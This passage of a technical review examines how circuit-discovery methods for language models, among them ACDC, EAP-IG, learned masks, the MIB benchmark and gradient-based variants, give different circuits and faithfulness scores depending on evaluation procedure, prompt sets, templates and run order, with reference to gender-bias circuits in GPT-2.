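So knowing the whole program is not enough to determine the right circuit, because one also has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. The perfect scores may not carry over to GPT-2, since the compiled circuits have only 10 and 15 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version and are unlikely to contain the backup components that trained models develop.

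Scrambling a network's weights makes it possible to test whether a method makes the opposite error of finding a circuit where there is none. Conmy and colleagues shuffled parts of the weights of a two-layer model that can continue repeated sequences. This destroys the ability but leaves the typical size of the activations much the same. They then used each method to search the scrambled model for a subgraph that imitates the original model's predictions.

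A method that succeeds on the scrambled network is probably fitting its circuit to the target instead of discovering one. All the methods did much better on the trained network. But the mask and the gradient score also made some progress on the scrambled one when zeros were the replacements, and the mask made a little with counterfactual values. Conmy and colleagues conclude that the mask and the gradient score are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

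### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Testing a circuit's faithfulness doesn't require a reference circuit, but the score depends heavily on how the researcher disables the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

They then rescored the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. To get this figure, they replaced the outputs of the components outside the circuit with averages, and treated each head as part of the circuit only at certain positions. Changing one choice at a time had these effects:

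- Cutting edges instead of whole components raised the score. With separate positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Using values from single counterfactual prompts instead of averages lowered it.
- Ignoring positions, so that each head counts as part of the circuit everywhere, also lowered it.
- Computing averages over more counterfactual prompts raised it.

Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely. Miller and colleagues point out that if Wang and colleagues had obtained one of these scores, they would have been much less confident in their circuit and might have chosen different edges.

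The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 138%. The original study averaged first, and on the real data the other order gives a substantially higher score.

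The average also hides large differences between prompts, with scores for a few sentences in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore look faithful when prompts where it overshoots cancel out prompts where it falls short.

Miller and colleagues don't recommend one procedure for every purpose. If the other components are replaced with zeros, the circuit has to work out both that the next word should be a name and which name it should be. With averages over similar sentences instead of zeros, the circuit is already given that the next word should be a name and only has to work out which one.

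The ranking of discovery methods can reverse depending on the test procedure, so some researchers now report several tests. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that runs six tests. Two measure faithfulness with different interventions. The other four check whether a circuit reappears on a new sample of the data, holds up when the inputs are reworded, outperforms random circuits of the same size and works on a related task.

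### The MIB benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, instead fixes the procedure for everyone. It supplies the counterfactual prompts and tests each method on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, adding and subtracting two-digit numbers, answering simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering school science questions from the ARC test.

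Each method provides circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. With f(k) for the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 if circuits of every size match the model exactly.

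Both integrals give most of their weight to large circuits. A method whose circuits are useless below 1% of the edges and perfect above it would have a CMD of only about 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1% is more than 300 edges, so CMD is of little use for judging circuits as small as the 68-edge one that ACDC found for Greater-Than.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB, scored on prompts the entrants had not seen. The table gives the figures for indirect objects. Better methods have a lower CMD and a higher CPR.

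| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Patching each edge | – | – | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Stable edges only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

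The last three rows are competition entries. One team got the best overall CPR by averaging the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG's scores. Another team recalculated EAP-IG's scores on many random samples of the prompts and dropped edges that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. This method did especially well on CMD, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its CMD was 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

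On Qwen, actually patching each edge did worse than EAP-IG, which only estimates the effects of patching. This is possible because EAP-IG's scores also reflect some of the interactions that patching one edge at a time misses. The comparison favours gradients and masks over exact patching of single edges, but Arad and colleagues' tables don't include ACDC.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a newer method on Llama called RelP, which changes how gradients pass through the model's nonlinear parts. RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two, but it was compared only with the methods in the original MIB paper, not with the competition entries.

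CMD may also penalise methods for correctly identifying components that work against the task. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that such methods add these components to their circuits early, which lowers the circuits' faithfulness. Suppose four heads contribute −2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 to a logit difference of 2. Adding them in order of absolute size gives faithfulness scores of −1.25, −0.25, 0.5 and 1. Adding the helpful heads first gives 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 1. These scores are half as far from 1 in total, so this order gets the better CMD even though the first order correctly ranks the heads by size.

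### Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

If a circuit explains how a model works, it should also fail where the model fails. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. They measured how often each circuit made the same choice as the model, separately for the prompts the model got right and the ones it got wrong.

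| Circuit | Size | Model right: average values | Model wrong: average values | Model right: counterfactual values | Model wrong: counterfactual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

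Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. Nearly all these circuits reproduce fewer, because they usually give the right answer where the model gives the wrong one. They seem to contain the mechanism for the task but not the influences that sometimes override it.

EAP-IG reproduces the most errors, but its circuit has 16 times as many edges as ACDC's. The comparison therefore can't show whether this result comes from choosing better edges or from keeping more of the model.

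One possible explanation is that errors are too rare for the methods to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's KL divergence, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on the other prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. But a gap remained even when errors were common. Gemma-2-2B got 38% of the discovery examples wrong on the harder ARC questions, and a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

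Another explanation is that the model makes most of its errors by a small margin, so any small disturbance can flip them. This accounts for part of the gap on the ARC questions, where comparing errors with correct answers that had equally small margins narrowed several of the differences. On indirect objects, a gap remained for every circuit in the table.

To find what the hand-drawn circuit lacks, the researchers then restored 63 combinations of head and position and tested the larger circuit on new prompts that included 225 errors. It reproduced 75.1% of these errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit, while agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Circuits with random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

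Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. Replacing what these heads read from a word such as "bone" with what they would read from "snack" corrected the name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced. The object should not affect who receives it, which may be why nobody had included these heads.

The same problem could affect circuits for gender bias. In Chintam and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small preferred the stereotypical version of a Professions sentence 84% of the time. A circuit could match this average and still follow the stereotype for professions where the model does not.

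### Different circuits from the same method and data

All these comparisons assume that a method gives one answer. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the indirect-object task several times with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so no order is more correct than another.

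The circuits had 353 edges on average, with 174 edges appearing in every run and 608 in at least one. When zeros were used instead of counterfactual values, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, with 302 appearing in every run and 6,951 in at least one.

When Edge Pruning was run repeatedly to minimise KL divergence, the two least similar circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.34. When it was trained only to pick the right name, the lowest index was 0.06. The circuits varied more with the second objective because more subgraphs can pick the right name than can match the model's whole output distribution.

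Chen and colleagues then deliberately searched for different circuits by penalising a masking method for reusing edges from an earlier result. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each produced the correct answer to every indirect-object prompt with all other edges set to zero. The two shared 96 edges, about twice the number expected by chance. The researchers argue that a model has many mechanisms for a task, all present in normal operation, and that a discovery method returns one of them.

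The smallest circuit has three edges, which run from the input through MLP 0 and head 10.7 to the output. It picks the right name 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which makes the right name less likely in the full model.

The three edges leave out everything that determines where the head attends, so it should attend equally to every word. It would then lower the score of the repeated name twice and that of the other name once, so the other name ends up with the higher score. If this is what happens, the circuit gets the right answer in a way that the full model does not. Some of the many circuits that work in isolation may therefore work only because of how they are tested.

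This objection doesn't apply to the first ACDC result, which used KL divergence and counterfactual values. An arbitrary choice of order changed a large part of the circuit in that result. Two runs of average size that shared only the 174 common edges would have a Jaccard index of 0.33. Most pairs probably share more, but the index is still well below 1.

Variation between runs of the same method sets a noise level for comparisons between methods. Suppose that ACDC's circuits have an average overlap index of 0.50 with each other and 0.45 with those from a learned mask. The two methods then disagree only slightly more than two runs of ACDC do, but reporting only the 0.45 would suggest that they disagree on about half of the model's mechanism.

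Chintam and colleagues report no repeated runs, so there is no such baseline for the overlap between DiffMask+ and mediation analysis on gender bias. Small gaps in AUC, such as ACDC's 0.869 against the mask's 0.823, also lack a baseline. Interpreting them would require knowing how much ACDC's score changes when it processes the heads in a different order.

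## How the choice of prompts changes the components found

Vig and colleagues and Chintam and colleagues both looked for the attention heads behind gender bias in GPT-2 small, but found them in different layers. The first six heads that Vig and colleagues' greedy search chose were all in layers 4 and 5. With all three of their methods, Chintam and colleagues found most of the heads in layers 8 to 11.

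Chintam and colleagues suggest that the datasets explain the difference. Vig and colleagues searched for heads on WinoBias and Winogender, where the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, whereas the Professions prompts require it to supply the pronoun. If this explanation is right, the heads found on one dataset are a poor guide to gender bias on another.

### What else differed between the two studies

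Another difference is that Vig and colleagues swapped only a head's attention weights, while Chintam and colleagues swapped its whole output. Swapping the whole output can reveal heads that swapping only the attention weights would miss.

The position of the swap also differed, and this may matter more. Vig and colleagues changed how heads attend from the pronoun in prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", then compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Both start with "was", so they differ only in the word predicted after it. Whatever a head writes at "she" can affect that prediction only if a head in a later layer carries it to "was". Layer 11 is the last layer, so its heads can't have any effect on prompts like this one, and heads in layers 9 and 10 have few routes to "was".

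Chintam and colleagues swapped heads at "that", where the model predicts the pronoun directly, so a head in any layer can affect the result. Vig and colleagues' choice of position would therefore push their results towards earlier layers, whatever the dataset.

Isolating the dataset's effect would require changing these things one at a time. For example, a researcher could add "was" to the WinoBias prompts and measure the probabilities of "caring" and "screaming" as the next word. The researcher could then patch each head's attention weights and, separately, its whole output, at "she" and at "was", to see which choice changes where the strongest heads are. If the strongest heads were still in layers 4 and 5 after swapping whole outputs at "was", the dataset would be the likely cause of the difference.

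With the 160 development prompts, this would take about 92,000 patched runs, roughly an eighth of the estimate for top-k mediation on the whole Professions dataset. Neither study includes such a comparison. The best evidence on how much the data matters comes from experiments that change only the prompts, though these use other tasks.

### New samples of the same task

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They ran EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages slopes between two prompts, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement.

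They changed the data in three ways and ran the whole search again after each change. The first, bootstrap resampling, made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. The second drew new datasets from the wider distribution behind the task, and the third reworded the prompts.

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The averages for paraphrasing leave out subject-verb agreement because Méloux and colleagues did not reword those very short prompts. The Llama circuits have errors of 0.74 to 0.80 on that task under the other two schemes, which raises those schemes' averages and makes paraphrasing look better. The last two columns exclude the task from every row.

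| Change to the data | Circuit error, reported | Jaccard index, reported | Circuit error, same tasks | Jaccard index, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.440 | 0.561 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.799 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

On the same tasks, paraphrased prompts and new datasets give circuits of about the same quality and stability. The bootstrap circuits have a lower error than before, but they overlap even less and still come last on both measures.

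Bootstrapping comes last, which is odd because bootstrap samples all come from one dataset and share many prompts, so they should produce more similar circuits than entirely new datasets do. On the indirect-object task, the bootstrap circuits in Llama-3.2-1B disagree with the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause that much disagreement, so the original datasets probably differed between the schemes, in size or in some other way.

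In the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuits for indirect objects that Méloux and colleagues found with various settings have only 3 to 12 edges. With so few edges, a small difference between circuits lowers the Jaccard index a lot. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges, for example, have an index of only 0.56. The Llama circuits also give a different answer from the model on about 70% of prompts or more, so their instability is weak evidence of how stable a working circuit would be.

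GPT-2 small's circuits are more stable. Its indirect-object circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.67 under bootstrapping, 0.88 with new datasets and 0.89 with paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. In their own results, only GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement meets this threshold.

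### Where the variation comes from

Méloux and colleagues also used exact patching to measure the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half its average effect. With plain attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the average, so the estimate adds noise.

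Averaging over many prompts removes most of this noise. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so for a typical edge, an uncertainty of 50% from one prompt falls to about 1.6% with 1,000 prompts. The remaining noise should matter mainly for edges close to the cutoff, where a small change in the score decides whether the edge is in the circuit. Similarly, in a list of the ten best heads, a small change in score can decide which head comes tenth.

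Other choices can matter more than the sample. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits while varying the data, the scoring method, the replacement values and the pruning all at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, which suggests that the search keeps selecting edges from the same region of the model. But only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

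The selected edges also changed with the strength of the corruption when the researchers made counterfactuals by adding random noise to the token vectors. The overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. Small and large disturbances evidently test different things, even when the original prompts are the same.

### A more stable way to score edges

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of the variation to a flaw in EAP-IG. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope between the two prompts by the total change in the activation. This gives every step the same weight, even if the activation changes little in some steps and a lot in others.

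Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies each slope by the change in that step. For an activation a, an output measure M and K steps, the two scores are:

$$\text{EAP-IG}=(a^K-a^0)\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a^k}\qquad \text{CEAP}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(a^{k+1}-a^k)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a^k}$$

In an example adapted from their proof, two components A and B feed separately into the output:

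| Step | Change in A | Slope for A | Change in B | Slope for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

A changes the output by 0.33 + 0 + 0.33 = 0.67, and B changes it by 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG also gives B a score of 1, but it multiplies A's total change of 1.67 by an average slope of 0.67, which gives A a score of 1.11. It therefore ranks A above B, even though most of A's change happens where the output doesn't respond.

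Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks components correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. The proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in a transformer, because its components also affect one another.

To test CEAP, its developers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task and searched for a circuit on each sample. They used two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. CEAP's four circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so CEAP improves stability without clearly finding better circuits.

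Both methods used 200 steps here, instead of the five that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used. This takes about 600 forward passes per prompt, compared with 146 for exact patching of every head in GPT-2 small. Exact patching is still the simpler way to get a list of heads in a small model.

### New sentence structures

Wu and colleagues kept the templates separate when they drew their samples, because they had found that the template affects the circuit far more than the sample does. They took 1,000 prompts from various templates and found a circuit for each. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups.

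For example, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" both need a verb that agrees with its subject. Their circuits have 712 and 754 edges, with a Jaccard index of only 0.13. The model has to work out whether the subject is singular or plural from different places in the two prompts. In the first, the subject "senators" is at the start of the sentence, and the verb "like" also shows that it is plural. In the second, the subject "parent" is the last word.

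Wu and colleagues then tried each circuit on the other prompt. The score is the probability of verbs in the right form minus the probability of verbs in the wrong form:

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

One circuit transfers fairly well and the other fails. Wu and colleagues conclude that the failed circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction. But everything outside the circuit keeps its values from the counterfactual prompt, "The teachers the parents", which already favours the wrong form. They don't report the score for that prompt. If that score is around −0.22, the borrowed circuit had no effect.

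Méloux and colleagues' high overlap for paraphrases may not contradict this, because they averaged edge scores over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. An average over many sentence forms can stay stable even if each form uses different edges. The paraphrase test also left out subject-verb agreement, the task with the two separate groups.

Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also tested whether models trained to have few nonzero weights reuse one circuit for all prompt templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell, but on one of the two tasks, the overlap with circuits for entirely different tasks grew by a similar amount. The increase may therefore come from fitting more functions into the same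 components.

Chintam and colleagues report one list of heads for all 17 Professions templates. Each template has 299 prompts, so they could have ranked the heads for each one separately without extra computation. This would show whether the five shared heads matter in every template or only in enough of them to raise the average.

### Prompts on which the model barely has a preference

The mix of prompts also affects how good a circuit looks. Faithfulness is the circuit's behaviour divided by the full model's, so it becomes extreme when the model's behaviour is close to zero. Suppose a circuit misses the model's score by 0.05. That is a 10% error if changing the prompt moves the model's score by 0.5, but a 5,000% error if the change moves it by only 0.001.

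Wu and colleagues found this pattern in real circuits, even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. For one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges was off by 27%, while some larger circuits were off by about 8,000%. Prompts with the worst relative errors tended to have smaller absolute errors. They recommend adding up the behaviour over all prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect objects.

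Small denominators explain only part of the relative errors. On prompts with a weak preference, importance was also spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of the total importance. In a gender-bias dataset, professions with weak stereotypes would probably need larger circuits than "nurse" does.

### Different edges that do the same job

Different circuits may still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by changing only how common the words in a prompt are. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other random words and then the first five words again, and the model has to repeat the target. The rule is always the same, so the model has no obvious need for a different mechanism for rare words.

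The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed words from all the bands in their natural proportions. They ran ACDC on three new datasets per condition in each of five models, which gave the 75 circuits. They chose each model's threshold on the mixed condition, so they didn't tune it to any one band.

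| Model | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions | Circuit accuracy, own condition | Circuit accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, a circuit extracted from rare words and one extracted from common words share little more than a third of their edges. Two circuits from the same frequency band overlap only slightly more, and each circuit works nearly as well on the other bands as on its own, so the low overlap is not good evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

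How well circuits transfer depends somewhat on the direction. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger and containing most of the edges in the others.

### What the circuits share

On their own, the edges that appear in all five conditions reach 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that appear in three or four conditions recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four models above 70 million parameters.

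The shared edges also make sense for the task. Transformers often copy sequences with two kinds of head, one that records which word came before each position and one that uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Both kinds appear in the strict core far more often than expected by chance. In the largest model, the strict core includes all 25 heads with the copying pattern. Most of the edges that appear in only one condition involve attention heads, and many of these heads attend to the first token or spread their attention widely.

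Bayat Makou and colleagues also say that adding edges specific to one band improves accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. But in every model, the reported improvement equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, and they say elsewhere that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The test therefore probably added every edge outside the strict core, including those shared by several conditions. If so, it mostly repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer.

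An experiment on the full models independently supports this. The researchers ran a model on a prompt from one band, but replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from another band's prompt. At the best layer, the four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. Later layers can therefore use the information whichever band it comes from.

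### Keeping too many edges

These differences are visible only if the test keeps exactly the edges that ACDC selected. The looser test, which keeps every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, can make a circuit that lacks most of what it needs look almost perfect. It inflates accuracy most in the largest model, where the strict core's accuracy rises from about 12% to about 97%.

Chintam and colleagues' lists of heads have to be at this coarser level, because swapping a head's output changes everything that reads from it. This should make lists of heads more stable than lists of edges. It also means the five heads that all three methods find could affect the pronoun through different connections in different templates, and the comparison would not show it.

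### Could the test have found a real difference?

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test would have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt indicates whether to copy a word from the prompt or give an answer memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged only copying, while removing the MLPs in the same layers damaged only the memorised answers.

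In these six models, circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, against 0.14 by chance, and were right only 58% of the time on the other rule, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the separation is this complete.

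It is less clear whether it would detect a partial one. The smallest advantage the researchers could reliably detect on a circuit's own band was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They found advantages of about that size, which disappeared when activations were replaced with zeros. But using zeros also reduced the circuits in the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which would hide a small difference too.

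They also treated each component as the same unit at every position, so they couldn't detect whether it processes rare and common words differently at particular positions or with different features of its output. When they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, the circuits again differed in structure and transferred well between bands, but those for rare words were no longer consistently larger.

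### Applying the transfer test to gender bias

Frequency bands and templates probably give different results because the model can process rare and common words through the same components if the sentence structure is the same. Moving the noun that determines the verb, however, changes which positions the model has to read from. Not every change of structure matters, though. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten words in the middle of their copying prompts, circuits for Pythia-160M still transferred well in both directions.

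WinoBias and the Professions prompts differ in structure and in the prediction they ask for, so the two lists of heads may well reflect different mechanisms. A transfer test could check this, whereas measuring the overlap between the lists can't. The test would swap the outputs of Vig and colleagues' ten heads on the Professions prompts and those of Chintam and colleagues' ten on WinoBias, then compare each effect with the effect on the dataset the heads came from. This takes only a few runs per prompt. Every swap should replace the head's whole output at the last word before the decisive prediction, so that the results don't reflect the difference in method between the two studies.

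Retraining the heads found on the Professions prompts barely changed the bias score on WinoBias, which weakly suggests that the two datasets involve different mechanisms. Chintam and colleagues warn that components behind one form of gender bias may not contribute to another, and that template-based datasets could make the selected heads less general.

### Components that every task needs

A component can also appear on every list because almost everything the model does depends on it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this by applying two gradient methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included addition, indirect objects and school science questions.

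For each of 1,000 prompts per task, one study listed the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks, then defined the task's circuit as the components on at least half of those lists. This shared circuit covered a median of 89% of each prompt's own list with EAP-IG and 78% with RelP, so by this measure the circuits are very consistent across prompts.

The circuits are not very specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuit for another task, compared with 5.4 points for RelP. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The index was only 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

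Much of this is due to the MLP blocks, which a model tends to need whatever the task. In the two Gemma models, they make up 94% and 98% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits. These results are therefore weak evidence about attention heads, the only components that Chintam and colleagues compared. In Llama-3.2-3B, though, the few heads shared by all the tasks' circuits also had general roles.

Searching at the finer scale of single MLP neurons gave the opposite result, finding components that were more specific to each task but much less consistent across prompts. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons did, but the neurons that recurred across prompts made up only about 4% of those found for each prompt.

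Chintam and colleagues searched on only one task. Their counterfactuals exclude heads that respond the same way to "nurse" and "man", but a head that copies any property of the subject to the end of the sentence would still rank highly. Such a head would probably also rank highly for subject-verb agreement, so running the same search on a task without gender would identify it.

### Finding circuits without counterfactual prompts

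Anyone who writes a counterfactual prompt has to decide what to vary. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases instead of counterfactuals in *Beyond Patching*. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, looks for what stays the same when the wording changes.

One method uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which gives the direction in which training would change each weight. The researchers average this gradient over several paraphrases of a prompt, which should partly cancel out anything that depends on the wording. With 16 paraphrases, random differences shrink to about a quarter of their original size.

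They then treat all the heads in a layer as one block, and the MLP matrices in a layer as another. For each block, they find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in the gradients across prompts. A unit u, such as a head, gets the score:

$$I(u)=\left\lVert\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat g_i\right\rVert\times\text{share}(u)$$

Here ĝ is the block's gradient for prompt i, scaled to length 1, and N is the number of prompts. The first factor is 1 if all the gradients point the same way, 0.71 for two gradients at right angles, and 0 for two opposite ones. The second factor is the unit's share of the main directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

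On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method matched or beat attribution patching and its variants. On the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, the ten heads it ranked highest all belonged to the published circuit. The method can rank components without counterfactual prompts, but researchers still need them to check the ranking, because the evaluation swaps in activations from corrupted prompts.

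A weight gradient measures how the loss would respond if a head's weights changed, rather than the head's current contribution, which an indirect effect measures. This could make the method better suited to choosing which heads to retrain than to explaining the current output.

The method is consistent across paraphrases partly because averaging keeps what the paraphrases share and discards the rest. If a model uses different heads for different sentence forms, as Wu and colleagues found for edges, the average would hide this. Researchers still have to choose the prompts, and paraphrases of "The nurse said that" would not reveal which heads the model uses on WinoBias.

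### Learned masks on changing data

These results come mainly from gradient methods and ACDC. The circuits from Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Li and Subramani all rely on gradients, as does Spectral Circuit Analysis. Exact patching supports only the finding that an edge's effect varies between prompts. The 75 frequency circuits come from ACDC, and a check using EAP-IG also found no consistent advantage for a circuit's own frequency band.

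None of these studies tests learned masks such as DiffMask+. The closest experiment is Bhaskar and colleagues' on CodeLlama-13B, where the circuits for two kinds of prompt shared few edges, but each circuit worked fairly well on the other kind of prompt. That resembles the pattern in the frequency experiment, but with only one run per kind of prompt, some of the difference between the circuits could be due to chance.

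DiffMask+ could be quite sensitive to the mix of prompts, because it can select only ten heads and its loss depends most on prompts where the stereotype is strong. If the model relies on different heads for two templates, DiffMask+ would tend to select the heads for the template with the stronger stereotypes. Adding more prompts of one kind could also change which heads it selects.

One could test this by training several masks on each of the 17 Professions templates. Masks trained on the same template would show how much the list of heads varies by chance, and any further difference between templates would be due to the data. Swapping the heads found for one template on prompts from the others would then show whether the differences between lists affect the pronoun the model predicts.
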